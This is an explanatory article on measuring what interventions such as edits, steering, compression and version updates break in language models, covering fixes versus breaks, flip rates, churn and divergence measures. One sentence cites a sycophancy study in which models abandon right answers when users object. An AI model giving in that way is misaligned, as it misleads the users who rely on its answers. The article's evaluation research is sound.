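# Measuring what an intervention breaks when it changes a model's answers

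## Why a higher accuracy can hide broken answers

Developers commonly measure a language model's ability with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and report its accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly. After they change the model, they run the benchmark again and report how much its accuracy rose or fell. The difference is the net result of fixes and breaks. A *fix* is an answer that was wrong before the model was changed and right afterward, and a *break* is one that was right before and wrong afterward. Accuracy rises whenever fixes outnumber breaks, however many breaks there are.

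An *intervention* is any deliberate change to a model or to its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). Interventions differ in how much of the model they affect. A model edit changes some of the weights (the model's learned numbers) to replace one fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring such edits, represents a fact as a triplet, such as (Rome, "is located in", Italy). The edit should change the triplet and leave the rest of the model's knowledge unchanged. This is hard because the new fact also has to hold when the wording changes. *ALOE* (2026) gives the example of editing a person's birthplace. The edit should carry over to rewordings of the question without changing the model's answer about the same person's employer.

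Activation steering leaves a model's weights unchanged. As the model generates text, the operator adds a fixed vector to its activations at one layer, multiplied by a coefficient that sets the strength. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) find the vector for a behaviour such as conciseness by contrasting prompts that express the behaviour with prompts that suppress it.

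Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data, for example to make it follow instructions or reason at length before answering. Compression makes the model cheaper to run, often by storing each weight in fewer bits, and the developer hopes the answers will stay the same. A version update replaces the whole model with its successor. Customers who use a model over the internet may have little choice about updating. As Xu and Wu (2026) point out in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, vendors retire old models on published schedules, and users must switch or lose access.

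### One gain, many tables

Suppose a model answers each of a benchmark's 500 questions once before an intervention and once after it, and a grader marks every answer right or wrong. Each question then falls into one of four cells.

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 325 | 25 (breaks) | 350 |
| **Wrong before** | 40 (fixes) | 110 | 150 |
| **Total** | 365 | 135 | 500 |

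Accuracy rises from 350 out of 500 (70%) to 365 out of 500 (73%). In total, 65 answers switched between correct and incorrect, more than four times the net gain of 15, but a report of this result would normally give only the gain of three percentage points.

The two accuracies determine only the table's row and column totals. Fixes must exceed breaks by 15, and there can be at most 150 fixes because the model started with 150 wrong answers. The number of breaks can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 135, and accuracy would still rise from 70% to 73%.

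| | Right both times | Breaks | Fixes | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No breaks | 350 | 0 | 15 | 135 |
| Running example | 325 | 25 | 40 | 110 |
| Many breaks | 275 | 75 | 90 | 60 |

With 75 breaks, more than a fifth of the answers that used to be right are now wrong. Someone who had checked and relied on those answers would be unlikely to consider the change a small improvement.

In real evaluations, a change in accuracy can come with no breaks, many breaks, or more breaks than fixes. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) reports results from having one model rewrite the prompts that another model received. This leaves the second model unchanged, but fixes and breaks are counted the same way. On a privacy task with 38 usable items, GPT-4.1 Mini had 10 fixes and no breaks, so the accuracy gain hid no broken answers. On 393 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o-mini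 had 31 fixes and 23 breaks, a net gain of eight from 54 changed answers. On 49 questions about hearsay evidence, the same model had eight fixes and nine breaks. A reader who saw only the net loss of one answer would have concluded that almost nothing had happened, although 17 answers had changed.

Compression offers the clearest cases because it is meant to leave accuracy unchanged. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one task. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of these comparisons, but in 128 of those 145 the compressed model got a different set of questions right.

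In *Positive-Congruent Training*, a paper on image classification, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) introduced the terms "negative flips" for breaks and "positive flips" for fixes, which much of the later literature uses. Yan and colleagues trained one network design twice on the same images, changing only the random starting values. Both networks reached 78.3% accuracy, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images.

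That result is also a warning, since some answers flip without any deliberate change to the model. To guard against this, Xu and Wu asked three successive versions of OpenAI's GPT the same 900 questions, 50 times per question and version. They counted a question as changed only if its share of right answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and the shift passed a significance test. Three version updates on three benchmarks gave nine comparisons, and all nine contained both reliable gains and reliable losses. In the six where average accuracy rose, the model got reliably worse at between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions. Xu and Wu had picked benchmarks on which these models' scores could still change substantially, so the rates would probably be lower on a test that the models nearly always pass.

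### When a break costs more than a fix earns

Subtracting breaks from fixes assumes that each fix offsets a break. This is doubtful for factual knowledge, because a person who needs the lost fact gets no benefit from the gained one. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that knowing one American president does not make up for forgetting another, nor does recalling a rule of a programming library make up for losing the syntax of a cloud service.

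People also learn where a system is reliable and act accordingly. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust its advice on elderly patients. The developer then ships a version with 98% accuracy that makes its errors on elderly patients. Because the doctor still trusts the advice on those patients, she makes mistakes that she did not make before.

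Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a game. Paid participants sorted objects as defective or sound with the help of an AI adviser that was right 80% of the time. Its errors followed a pattern that players could discover, such as being wrong on all blue squares. Accepting a right recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and working out the answer without the adviser earned nothing. Halfway through the 150 rounds, some players received an update that was right 85% of the time. If the update made no new kinds of error, earnings went up. If it made errors where the old version had been right, teams did worse than those with no update, because the players had to learn the pattern again. The size of this effect surely depends on the payoffs, since one accepted mistake cancelled the earnings from four correct answers. With a smaller penalty, the more accurate version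 might have come out ahead. But the same mechanism can operate in any setting where users have stopped checking the model's answers.

For some behaviours, there is no sensible way to say how many fixes make up for one break. Ong and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering a model towards harmless compliance, or just towards a certain style of output, made it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Suppose that five of the 25 breaks in the running example were such refusals, and that the 40 fixes were answers about capital cities. The three-point gain would be accurate but nearly useless for deciding whether to release the model.

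Breaks can also be concentrated in the part of a test that matters most. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, compared five versions of GPT-3.5 as detectors of toxic comments. In 87.9% of the cases where accuracy rose, at least one correct prediction broke, though one break is a low threshold for test sets of 174 and 1,000 items. In the smaller set, which consisted of GitHub discussions, toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the items but 90% of the breaks.

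### When net accuracy is enough

All of this assumes that it matters *which* questions a model gets right, and often it does not. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as random draws from a vast unseen pool, and the score as an estimate of an underlying skill. On this view no particular question matters, since another draw would have produced different ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) argues that most evaluations are about the underlying skill, and that the specific questions matter only in special cases, such as a driving test whose questions are public or a famous open problem that somebody wants solved.

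Net accuracy is enough for many benchmarks. If the 500 questions in the running example were multiplication problems from a random generator, nobody would need those particular 500 answers. A user with a new problem would have roughly a 73% chance of getting a right answer, up from 70%, and the 25 breaks would not matter to that user.

The disagreement is mostly about what the questions represent. One way to settle it for a given test is to imagine replacing each question with another from the same source. If nobody would mind, the questions are interchangeable. Multiplication problems are interchangeable, but drug interactions that a clinic looks up every day are not.

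In many benchmarks, items are interchangeable within a subject but not across subjects. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compares two pairs of small open models on 2,000 questions from physics, law, psychology and economics. Overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, but in physics more questions got reliably worse than got better. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, but law was the one subject where results got worse. The Llama result is firmer, because randomly shuffling the version labels could produce as many worsened questions as Qwen had. A physicist and an economist would therefore be wrong to draw the same conclusion from Llama's overall gain.

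Ma and colleagues reach a similar middle position for practical reasons. In their study, 10.9% of individual predictions broke across updates, so an alarm for every break would go off constantly. They propose monitoring *slices*, which are meaningful groups of items such as toxic comments aimed at code, and raising an alarm when performance on a slice falls by more than a set amount.

### Paired evaluation

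Two published accuracies aren't enough to fill in the two-by-two table. That requires a *paired evaluation*, in which both models answer the same items with the same prompts, and the same grader marks both sets of answers. Miller and Wang are interested in the average, but they also recommend pairing because it makes smaller differences detectable. Wang illustrates the benefit with a school exam. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. Giving both students the same exam rules out that explanation.

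Keeping the prompts the same matters because rewording them can also break answers. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), rewording the items of an English multiple-choice test turned 102 wrong answers into right ones and 149 right answers into wrong ones. An evaluator who changed the model and reworded the prompts at the same time could not tell which change broke a given answer.

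The grader can distort reported accuracy even more. Benchmark software usually has to extract a final answer from a longer text before marking it. Singh raised one model's reported accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 0.232 to 0.566 by applying a different extraction rule to exactly the same output. Using the same grader for both models removes the crudest form of this error, but the choice of grader can still determine the conclusion. When Xu and Wu compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol on following instructions, accuracy fell by 3.9 points under a strict grader and by 0.04 points under a loose one that allowed differences in surface format. Both figures are correct. The strict one is relevant to a company whose software parses the output automatically, while a person reading the answers can probably rely on the loose one.

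A comparison also needs a rule for missing answers. Mitra and Mahmud dropped items that the provider's filter had blocked and compared only matched items. Xu and Wu counted an answer that a program could not read as a failure, because it is as bad for the customer as a wrong answer. Either rule is defensible if it applies to both models.

### Greedy decoding and sampling

The decoding rule also has to match, because it affects what "right" means for a single question. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and the decoding rule picks one. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt gives the same answer every time. *Sampling* draws a token at random according to the probabilities. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains how a parameter called temperature connects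 the two. At a temperature of 1, sampling uses the model's own probabilities unchanged. Higher values flatten the probabilities, and as the value approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding. A lower temperature does not improve the text in every respect, since the most probable sequence is often short, repetitive or bland, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

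Greedy decoding marks each question right or wrong, while sampling gives it a *solve rate*, the share of repeated answers that are right. For a true-or-false question that the model answers with a single token, greedy decoding is right exactly when the right token has a probability above one half. If an intervention lowers that probability from 0.95 to 0.55, the greedy answer is still right and no break is counted, but a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a break.

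Cacioli measured how often this happens by comparing single greedy answers from the two Llama models with ten sampled answers per question. Greedy decoding showed no change on 179 of the 425 questions whose solve rate had reliably changed. Of the 329 questions that flipped under greedy decoding, 83 had no reliable change in solve rate.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, because doing so changes what is being measured. Suppose that across a set of true-or-false questions, the probability of the right token is spread evenly between one third and 1. Sampling gives an average accuracy of about 67%. Greedy decoding gives 75%, because it is right whenever the probability exceeds one half, which is the case for three quarters of the questions. A comparison that used sampling before an intervention and greedy decoding after it would therefore show an eight-point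 gain even if the intervention had no effect.

Evaluators can no longer choose greedy decoding for some recent commercial models. The three GPT versions that Xu and Wu studied do not accept a temperature setting, and Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet ignores it, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. An evaluator has to ask such a model each question repeatedly to learn the model's solve rate on it. Xu and Wu had to collect 135,000 answers to compare three models on 900 questions.

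## Counting fixes and breaks: flip rates, churn and ratios

Researchers have turned the two-by-two table of fixes and breaks into at least half a dozen metrics. Most of them divide the number of breaks by different denominators, so in the running example, where 25 of 500 answers broke, a developer could truthfully report the damage as 5%, 7.1% or 18.5%.

| Metric | Formula | Running example |
|---|---|---|
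| Negative flip rate (NFR) | breaks / all items | 25/500 = 5% |
| Break rate | breaks / answers right before | 25/350 = 7.1% |
| Fix rate | fixes / answers wrong before | 40/150 = 26.7% |
| Negative flip impact | breaks / answers wrong after | 25/135 = 18.5% |
| Break-to-fix ratio | breaks / fixes | 25/40 = 0.625 |
| Churn | items with a different answer / all items | 13% to 35% |

Churn is a range here because the table of fixes and breaks does not show how often the model repeated its answer on the 110 questions it got wrong both times.

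### Two rates called NFR

Yan and colleagues introduced the negative flip rate (NFR) for image classifiers. It is the number of breaks divided by the number of all test items. In the running example, the NFR is 5% and the matching rate for fixes is 40/500, or 8%, so accuracy rises by three points. Anyone who has the NFR and the published accuracies can therefore work out the rate of fixes by adding the NFR to the accuracy gain. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (Cai, Mansimov and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a one-point gain made up of fixes on 6% of the test cases and breaks on 5%.

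The drawback of NFR is that it can never exceed the old model's accuracy, because the new model can only break answers that the old one got right. If the old model was right on 4% of a hard test and the new model gets all of those questions wrong, the NFR is only 4%. The break rate is 100%, because it divides by the number of answers that were right before. Someone who has checked an answer and wants to keep using it needs the break rate.

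Some papers use NFR to mean the break rate. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) computes NFR only over the items the old model got right, because only right answers can break. This gives 7.1% for the running example, while the original formula gives 5%. Multiplying the break rate by the old model's accuracy gives the original NFR (0.7 × 7.1% = 5%), but this works only if the paper reports that accuracy for the same items.

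The term "flip rate" also has more than one meaning. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) examines how teaching a model one new fact disturbs its answers about connected facts. It uses "flip rate" for the share of previously right answers that become wrong, which is the break rate. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, study what models do when a user objects to their answer. They warn that a single flip rate combines fixes, where the model corrects its own mistake, with breaks, where it gives in and abandons a right answer.

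### Why breaks weigh more in an accurate model

Break rate and fix rate also have different denominators, so comparing them directly is misleading. Let *a* be the accuracy before the intervention. Of the answers that were right, a share of (1 − break rate) stays right. The wrong answers make up 1 − *a* of the test, and a share of them equal to the fix rate becomes right. Adding the two groups gives the new accuracy:

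accuracy after = *a* × (1 − break rate) + (1 − *a*) × fix rate

For the running example, this is 0.70 × (1 − 0.071) + 0.30 × 0.267 = 0.65 + 0.08 = 0.73.

Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty (2026) derive this identity in *HalluPrism* and conclude that, once accuracy is above one half, lowering the break rate by a point helps accuracy more than raising the fix rate by a point. The difference grows quickly as accuracy rises. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, a break rate of 5% makes 45 right answers wrong, so the intervention has to fix 45 of the 100 wrong answers just to keep accuracy the same. With a fix rate of 40%, it would lower accuracy by half a point. At 99% accuracy, the same break rate would make about 50 right answers wrong, so accuracy would fall even if the intervention fixed all ten errors.

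Prakash and colleagues tested two ways to correct models that answer questions about images. Without correction, Qwen3-VL got 87.4% of 340 items about the relative positions of objects right. Adding the same general reasoning prompt to every item lowered accuracy to 76.2%. A more selective method reran each item with a degraded or blank image or an altered question, then used the model's responses to choose one of three corrective prompts. This gave an accuracy of 87.6%. The general prompt broke 15.5% of the right answers, and the selective method broke 2.7%. The published percentages correspond to 46 breaks and 8 fixes for the general prompt, and 8 breaks and 9 fixes for the selective method. The two methods fixed about the same number of errors, so almost all of the 11-point gap in accuracy comes from breaks.

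This was a favourable case for the selective method. Across all 16 model-dataset combinations, average accuracy was 75.7% with the general prompt, 75.9% with the selective method and 76.6% with no intervention.

### How many of the errors are new

Cai and colleagues define the *negative flip impact* as NFR divided by the new model's error rate, which gives the share of the new model's errors that are breaks. In the running example it is 25/135, so nearly one in five of the new model's errors is one that the old model did not make.

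Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, had already proposed two equivalent scores. *Backward trust compatibility* is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right, or one minus the break rate (92.9% in the running example). *Backward error compatibility* is the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made, or one minus the negative flip impact (81.5%). They recommend reporting both, because a nearly perfect new model will score well on trust compatibility even if most of its few errors are new.

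New errors matter most where people or software have adapted to the old ones. Srivastava and colleagues imagine a finance department that scans receipts with a text-recognition model and checks the company names against a list of known fakes, such as "G00gle llc." with two zeros. Retraining the model on more data improves its overall accuracy. But zeros are often labeled as the letter O in the new data, so the model now reads the fake name as "Google llc.", which is not on the list, and the fraudulent receipt goes through.

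Because these metrics all count the same breaks, readers can check published figures against one another. Srivastava and colleagues trained a simple credit-risk model twice on the same data with different random seeds (the starting points for the random choices in training). They report an average accuracy of 70.5% for both versions, a trust compatibility of 94.5% and an error compatibility of 78.3%. The trust score implies that 3.9% of all items broke (5.5% of 70.5%), while the error score implies 6.4% (21.7% of 29.5%). The three figures therefore cannot all be right, though an accuracy of about 80% would reconcile the two scores.

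Negative flip impact, the share of a new model's errors that are breaks, depends heavily on the new model's error rate. Cai and colleagues studied parsers, which link each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. When they replaced one type of parser with another, 3.84% of whole-sentence parses broke, and these breaks made up 11% of the new parser's sentence errors. Counted by word, the same update broke 2.14% of the links, but these breaks made up 26% of the errors. The word-level share is higher because the new parser got about 8% of the words wrong, against about 34% of the sentences.

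A worse problem with using negative flip impact to rank updates is that fixing more old errors raises the metric, because each fix removes an error from the denominator. With 25 breaks and no fixes, the running example would have 175 errors and a negative flip impact of 14%. With the actual 40 fixes, the impact is 18.5%. If the intervention had fixed all 150 old errors, the 25 breaks would be the only errors left, and the impact would be 100% even though accuracy would be 95%.

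Yan and colleagues compare tests of different difficulty in another way. They divide NFR by the value it would have if the two models' errors were unrelated, which is the old accuracy multiplied by the new error rate. For the running example that value is 0.70 × 0.27, or 18.9%, so the *relative NFR* is 5/18.9, or about 26%. The new model therefore breaks about a quarter as many answers as it would if the errors were unrelated. This is normal for models with similar training, which tend to get the same items wrong. When Yan and colleagues trained a small image network twice, the NFR was 6.4% and the relative NFR was 30%.

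### Breaks per fix

The break-to-fix ratio is calculated from only two cells of the table, the breaks and the fixes. A ratio of 0.625 means five breaks for every eight fixes. The ratio is below one exactly when accuracy rises, so knowing only whether it is above or below one adds nothing to knowing whether accuracy rose or fell. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) uses the inverse, called the win-loss ratio, which is 1.6 in the running example.

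The ratio doesn't show how many answers changed. An update with five breaks and eight fixes on the same 500 questions would also have a ratio of 0.625, though it changed only a fifth as many answers and raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. It would also be much weaker evidence of a real improvement, because the counts are so small. The ratio is undefined if there are no fixes.

Comparing ratios of breaks to fixes between models of different accuracy is also unfair. Suppose an intervention breaks 10% of right answers and fixes 10% of wrong ones. On a model that is right half the time, breaks and fixes are equal and the ratio is one. On a model that is right 90% of the time, there are nine breaks for every fix, because there are nine times as many right answers to break as wrong ones to fix.

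### How to get a good score with a bad model

A useless change can score well on any one of these metrics. Yan and colleagues note that copying the old model brings NFR to zero but leaves the error rate unchanged. If the 500 questions are all true-or-false and an intervention reverses every answer, it fixes every old error, so a report of the fix rate alone would show a perfect result.

| | Accuracy after | NFR | Break rate | Fix rate | Break-to-fix ratio | Negative flip impact |
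|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% | undefined | 0% |
| Running example | 73% | 5% | 7.1% | 26.7% | 0.625 | 18.5% |
| 25 breaks, all old errors fixed | 95% | 5% | 7.1% | 100% | 0.17 | 100% |
| Every answer reversed | 30% | 70% | 100% | 100% | 2.33 | 100% |

Reporting the fix rate and break rate together exposes both tricks, but the two rates still depend on the choice of questions. If a developer adds 500 easy questions that both models answer correctly, the 25 breaks become 2.5% of all items and 2.9% of the formerly right answers. The fix rate, the break-to-fix ratio and the negative flip impact stay the same, because none of them counts questions that both models answered correctly. Such padding can be unintentional, since many benchmarks contain a large share of questions that are easy for current models.

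Hand-picking questions can also raise the rates. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, suggest measuring NFR on either an ordinary test set or a collection of critical use cases. The critical cases are better for deciding whether to release a model, but NFR measured on them can't be compared with NFR from a general benchmark.

Xie and colleagues also propose a remedy for the do-nothing trick, which is to train the new model to make as few errors as possible while keeping NFR at zero or below a chosen constant. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that learns to decline questions it cannot answer from an image. The only possible change is from an answer to a refusal, so a break occurs when the model withholds an answer that would have been right. A model that never refused would have no breaks,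 so the paper sets a limit on lost right answers and, within it, tries to raise the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines.

### Churn and its limits

Cormier and colleagues introduced churn because developers at companies often retrain a model many times and want to know what each new version changes. Churn is the share of items on which the old and new versions give different answers, whether or not either answer is right. In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024) give the example of a loan applicant whom the old model would have approved but the new one rejects, even though the new model is more accurate on average.

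The accuracies before and after an intervention don't determine churn, but churn must be at least as large as the difference between them. Every fix and every break is a changed answer, so churn is at least the sum of fixes and breaks. The change in accuracy is the difference between fixes and breaks, which can't be larger than their sum.

If each question has only one right answer, the upper limit on the number of changed answers is the sum of the two models' errors. Two models that are both right must give the same answer, so a changed answer means at least one of them was wrong. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, prove this limit for classifiers with any number of categories.

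Cormier and colleagues illustrate how much churn can vary for the same accuracy gain, using one classifier that is right 90% of the time and a new one that is right 91% of the time. At best, the new classifier keeps all the old right answers and corrects errors on 1% of items, so churn is 1%. At worst, the two make no errors in common. The new classifier then corrects all of the old one's errors (10% of items) and makes new ones on another 9%, so churn is 19%. A developer who labels the differences by hand to confirm the improvement would need to label only ten at 1% churn but almost 1,000 at 19%, where barely more than half of the differences are improvements.

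The two accuracies in the running example, 70% and 73%, are consistent with churn of anywhere from 3% to 57%. The full table narrows the range to between 13% and 35%. The 65 fixes and breaks are all changes, which gives the minimum of 13%. The model may also have switched from one wrong option to another on any of the 110 questions it got wrong both times, which brings the maximum to 175 out of 500, or 35%. Cormier and colleagues did not face this uncertainty because their classifiers had only two possible answers, so two classifiers that were both wrong on a question had given the same answer.

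Whether a change from one wrong answer to another matters depends on how the answer is used. It doesn't affect an exam score, but Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, argue that it matters to users who have learned to work around a model's familiar mistakes. They propose an extended NFR that counts every item on which the new model is wrong and gives a different answer from the old model. In the running example, this rate is between 5%, if the answer stayed the same on all 110 repeated errors, and 27%, if it changed on all of them.

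On questions with several right answers, a switch from one right answer to another also counts as churn, so the upper limit no longer holds and even two perfect models could have high churn. Two bad models that make identical mistakes have no churn, so low churn is good only if the old model was good enough to keep. Churn is convenient because computing it doesn't require knowing the right answers. Cormier and colleagues describe running both versions on a billion unlabelled examples and labelling only those on which the two disagree.

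### Training models to break less

Cormier and colleagues also tried to reduce churn by training the new classifier on altered labels. Where the old classifier had been right, they blended the correct label with its score, and where it had been wrong, they used a weakened version of the correct label. Across nine combinations of dataset and learning method, this lowered churn by between 14% and 46%, with almost no effect on accuracy. In three of the nine, however, the ratio of wins to losses got slightly worse because the method removed proportionally more fixes than breaks. The churn figures alone don't show this.

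Bansal and colleagues, whose doctor and sorting game showed how breaks harm users, penalised new errors during training rather than all changes. Yan and colleagues then pursued the same aim with *distillation*, in which a new model learns to imitate an existing one's outputs. Plain distillation also teaches the new model the old one's mistakes, so their variant, focal distillation, gives six times as much weight to imitating the old model on training images that the old model classified correctly. For two copies of a small network, focal distillation reduced NFR from 6.4% to 2.4% and raised the error rate slightly, from 30.3% to 30.5%. Plain distillation reduced NFR only to 3.9%. When they raised the weight to 21 times, NFR went back up to 6.9% and the error rate rose to 33.6%.

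Averaging the outputs of many networks worked even better. With 16 networks in both the old and new groups, NFR was 1.7%, even though the new group had no information about the old one. Each network makes some arbitrary errors, and averaging cancels many of them, but it requires running 16 networks for every image. Later work has tried to protect old answers with less computation, but this still conflicts with learning new things. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) deals with classifiers that must learn additional categories, and warns that preserving the model's margins on old categories can leave it with too little training on the new ones.

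Xie and colleagues studied the problem in language models. They replaced BERT, an early language model, with several newer or larger models and fine-tuned each for the same classification tasks. In recognising duplicate questions, moving to a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 points but broke 2.8% of all items, eight times the gain. On a small paraphrase test, switching to a model called ELECTRA left average accuracy unchanged with an NFR of 5.4%, so fixes must have occurred at the same rate. For the update to the larger BERT, distillation lowered the average NFR from 4.6% to 2.9%, and a majority vote among five models lowered it to 3.6%.

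A parser has to build a whole structure, whereas a classifier chooses from a short list of labels, and many different structures may be nearly as good as the best one. Cai and colleagues therefore had the new model generate several candidate parses and the old model pick the one it rated most probable. This reduced breaks more than distillation or averaging did, but the developer has to keep the old model running.

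MUSCLE avoids that drawback because it needs the old model only during training. It is designed for companies that fine-tune a general language model for each task with an *adapter*, a small set of additional weights. When the general model changes, the company has to train a new adapter, which can break answers. Echterhoff and colleagues start from the new adapter and train it further on the same task data. At each token, they check whether the adapter currently predicts the right token. If it does, they train it to match the new model's probabilities. If not, they train it to match the old model's.

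On a multiple-choice test of everyday language understanding, the ordinary update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 barely changed accuracy (72.7% to 72.9%) but had an NFR of 10.3%. With the additional training, NFR fell by 40%, to 6.1%, and accuracy rose to 79.5%. Some of that reduction is due to the higher accuracy, because a model that makes fewer errors can have fewer breaks. The relative NFR, which adjusts for this, fell by about a fifth, from 52% to 41%.

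These metrics are harder to apply to free text. Echterhoff and colleagues scored summaries by their word overlap with a reference summary and counted any drop as a negative flip. By that count, the update to Llama 2 made 49% of the summaries worse, although the average score rose slightly. A count of drops is a poor measure of harm when nearly every score moves a little, so they also report the average drop and the average gain.

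They also found that updates with smaller gains tended to have more negative flips. The pattern is clearest on a set of school mathematics problems. Each break rate in this table is the published NFR divided by the old model's accuracy.

| Update | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | NFR | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | 26.7% | 29.9% | 11.6% | 43% |
| Llama 1 to 2 | 24.5% | 33.1% | 8.5% | 35% |
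| Phi 1.5 to 2 | 30.0% | 48.2% | 5.9% | 20% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5 | 3.4% | 30.0% | 2.0% | 59% |

NFR falls steadily as the gain gets larger. The break rate also falls until the last row, where the update with the largest gain and the lowest NFR broke more than half of the answers that used to be right. That update's NFR could not have exceeded 3.4%, because Phi 1 solved so few problems. The two largest gains are both in the Phi family, so the pattern may partly reflect how its developers trained those models. A large gain is some evidence that an update broke few answers overall, but it is very little reassurance to anyone who relied on the answers the old model got right.

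## Measuring change without an answer key

Counting fixes and breaks requires an answer key, and most of what people ask a language model doesn't come with one. An evaluator can still compare the old model with the new one directly. The simplest measure is answer agreement, which is one minus churn. It works even when a vendor hides the model's probabilities, but it misses shifts too small to change an answer. To detect those, an evaluator needs the probabilities.

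### Probabilities on a single question

Suppose a model assigns a probability to each of four options and picks the most probable one. The usual measure of how far an intervention moved these probabilities is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL(old ‖ new) = sum over options of *p*(old) × ln[*p*(old) / *p*(new)]

It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Here are two invented questions:

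| | A | B | C | D | KL | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | | A |
| Question 1, after | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.057 | B |
| Question 2, before | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | | A |
| Question 2, after | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.230 | A |

On question 1, options C and D contribute nothing because their probabilities didn't change, so the divergence is 0.50 × ln(0.50/0.35) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.45), or 0.057. The divergence on question 2 is four times as large, but only the answer to question 1 changed.

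The reason is the *margin*, the gap between the probabilities of the two most probable options, which was originally 0.20 on question 1 and 0.85 on question 2. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, proves that an answer can change only if the *total variation*, the amount of probability that moved from some options to others, is at least half the original margin. On question 1 the total variation was 0.15, more than the 0.10 required. On question 2 it was 0.30, less than the 0.425 required, so the answer could not change.

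The value of KL divergence depends on which model comes first in the formula, so a report has to state which order it uses. *TempQuant* (2026) gives an example in which compression has changed a model's top token, and lowering the compressed model's temperature then reduces the divergence in one order and increases it in the other. Software can also compute the divergence inaccurately. According to *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026), the standard function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, is least reliable for the compressed models closest to the original. In the paper's comparison of two ways of running the same model, the function's result was off by more than 600% in 32-bit arithmetic.

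### Longer answers

Free text is harder to compare because once two outputs differ by a word, each model is continuing a different text. Evaluators avoid this with *teacher forcing*, in which one model writes an answer and both models then assign a probability to each token of that fixed text.

*Likelihood drift* is one measure that uses teacher forcing. Sheng and Lu take text written by the old model and subtract the new model's average log probability per token from the old model's. If the old model's average is −0.2 and the new model's is −0.5, the drift is 0.3, so a typical token is about 74% as probable under the new model as under the old one. They also calculate drift on the new model's text, where they subtract the old model's average from the new model's.

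*Divergent Token Metrics* (Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues, 2023) instead compares the tokens that the original and compressed models rank first. It counts the positions where these tokens differ and records the first such position. Under greedy decoding, the two models would write identical text up to that point. Calculating both measures takes only one pass of the compressed model over the original model's output.

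Two models can agree on nearly every token and still rarely give identical answers. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) compares a lightly compressed Qwen3-8B with the original on 15 prompts and reports a median per-token agreement of 98.2%. If disagreements were spread at random, the first would come after about 55 tokens on average, and a 364-token answer would be identical about once in 750 attempts. Real disagreements tend to cluster, as Felicio found, so identical answers are probably more common than that. A first disagreement may also be harmless, such as a swap between two synonyms.

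Developers of compression methods have long relied on *perplexity*, which is calculated from the average log probability a model assigns to a reference text. Deiseroth and colleagues prove that two sets of predictions can have almost the same perplexity while their top tokens differ at every position. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) by adding random noise to the log probabilities of Llama 2 13B. Perplexity stayed at 5.70, while the share of tokens in a Wikipedia text that the model predicted correctly fell from 61.3% to 21.5%. The noise raised some log probabilities and lowered others, and these changes cancelled out in the average, just as fixed and broken answers cancel out in accuracy.

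### Why low-margin answers flip first

Dutta and colleagues are better known for making flips a standard check on compressed models. They took five chat models with between 6 and 70 billion parameters, compressed them with up to six *quantization* schemes, which store numbers in fewer bits, and tested them on seven question-answering tasks. They define flips as fixes plus breaks. This leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have added 20–40% on multiple-choice tasks.

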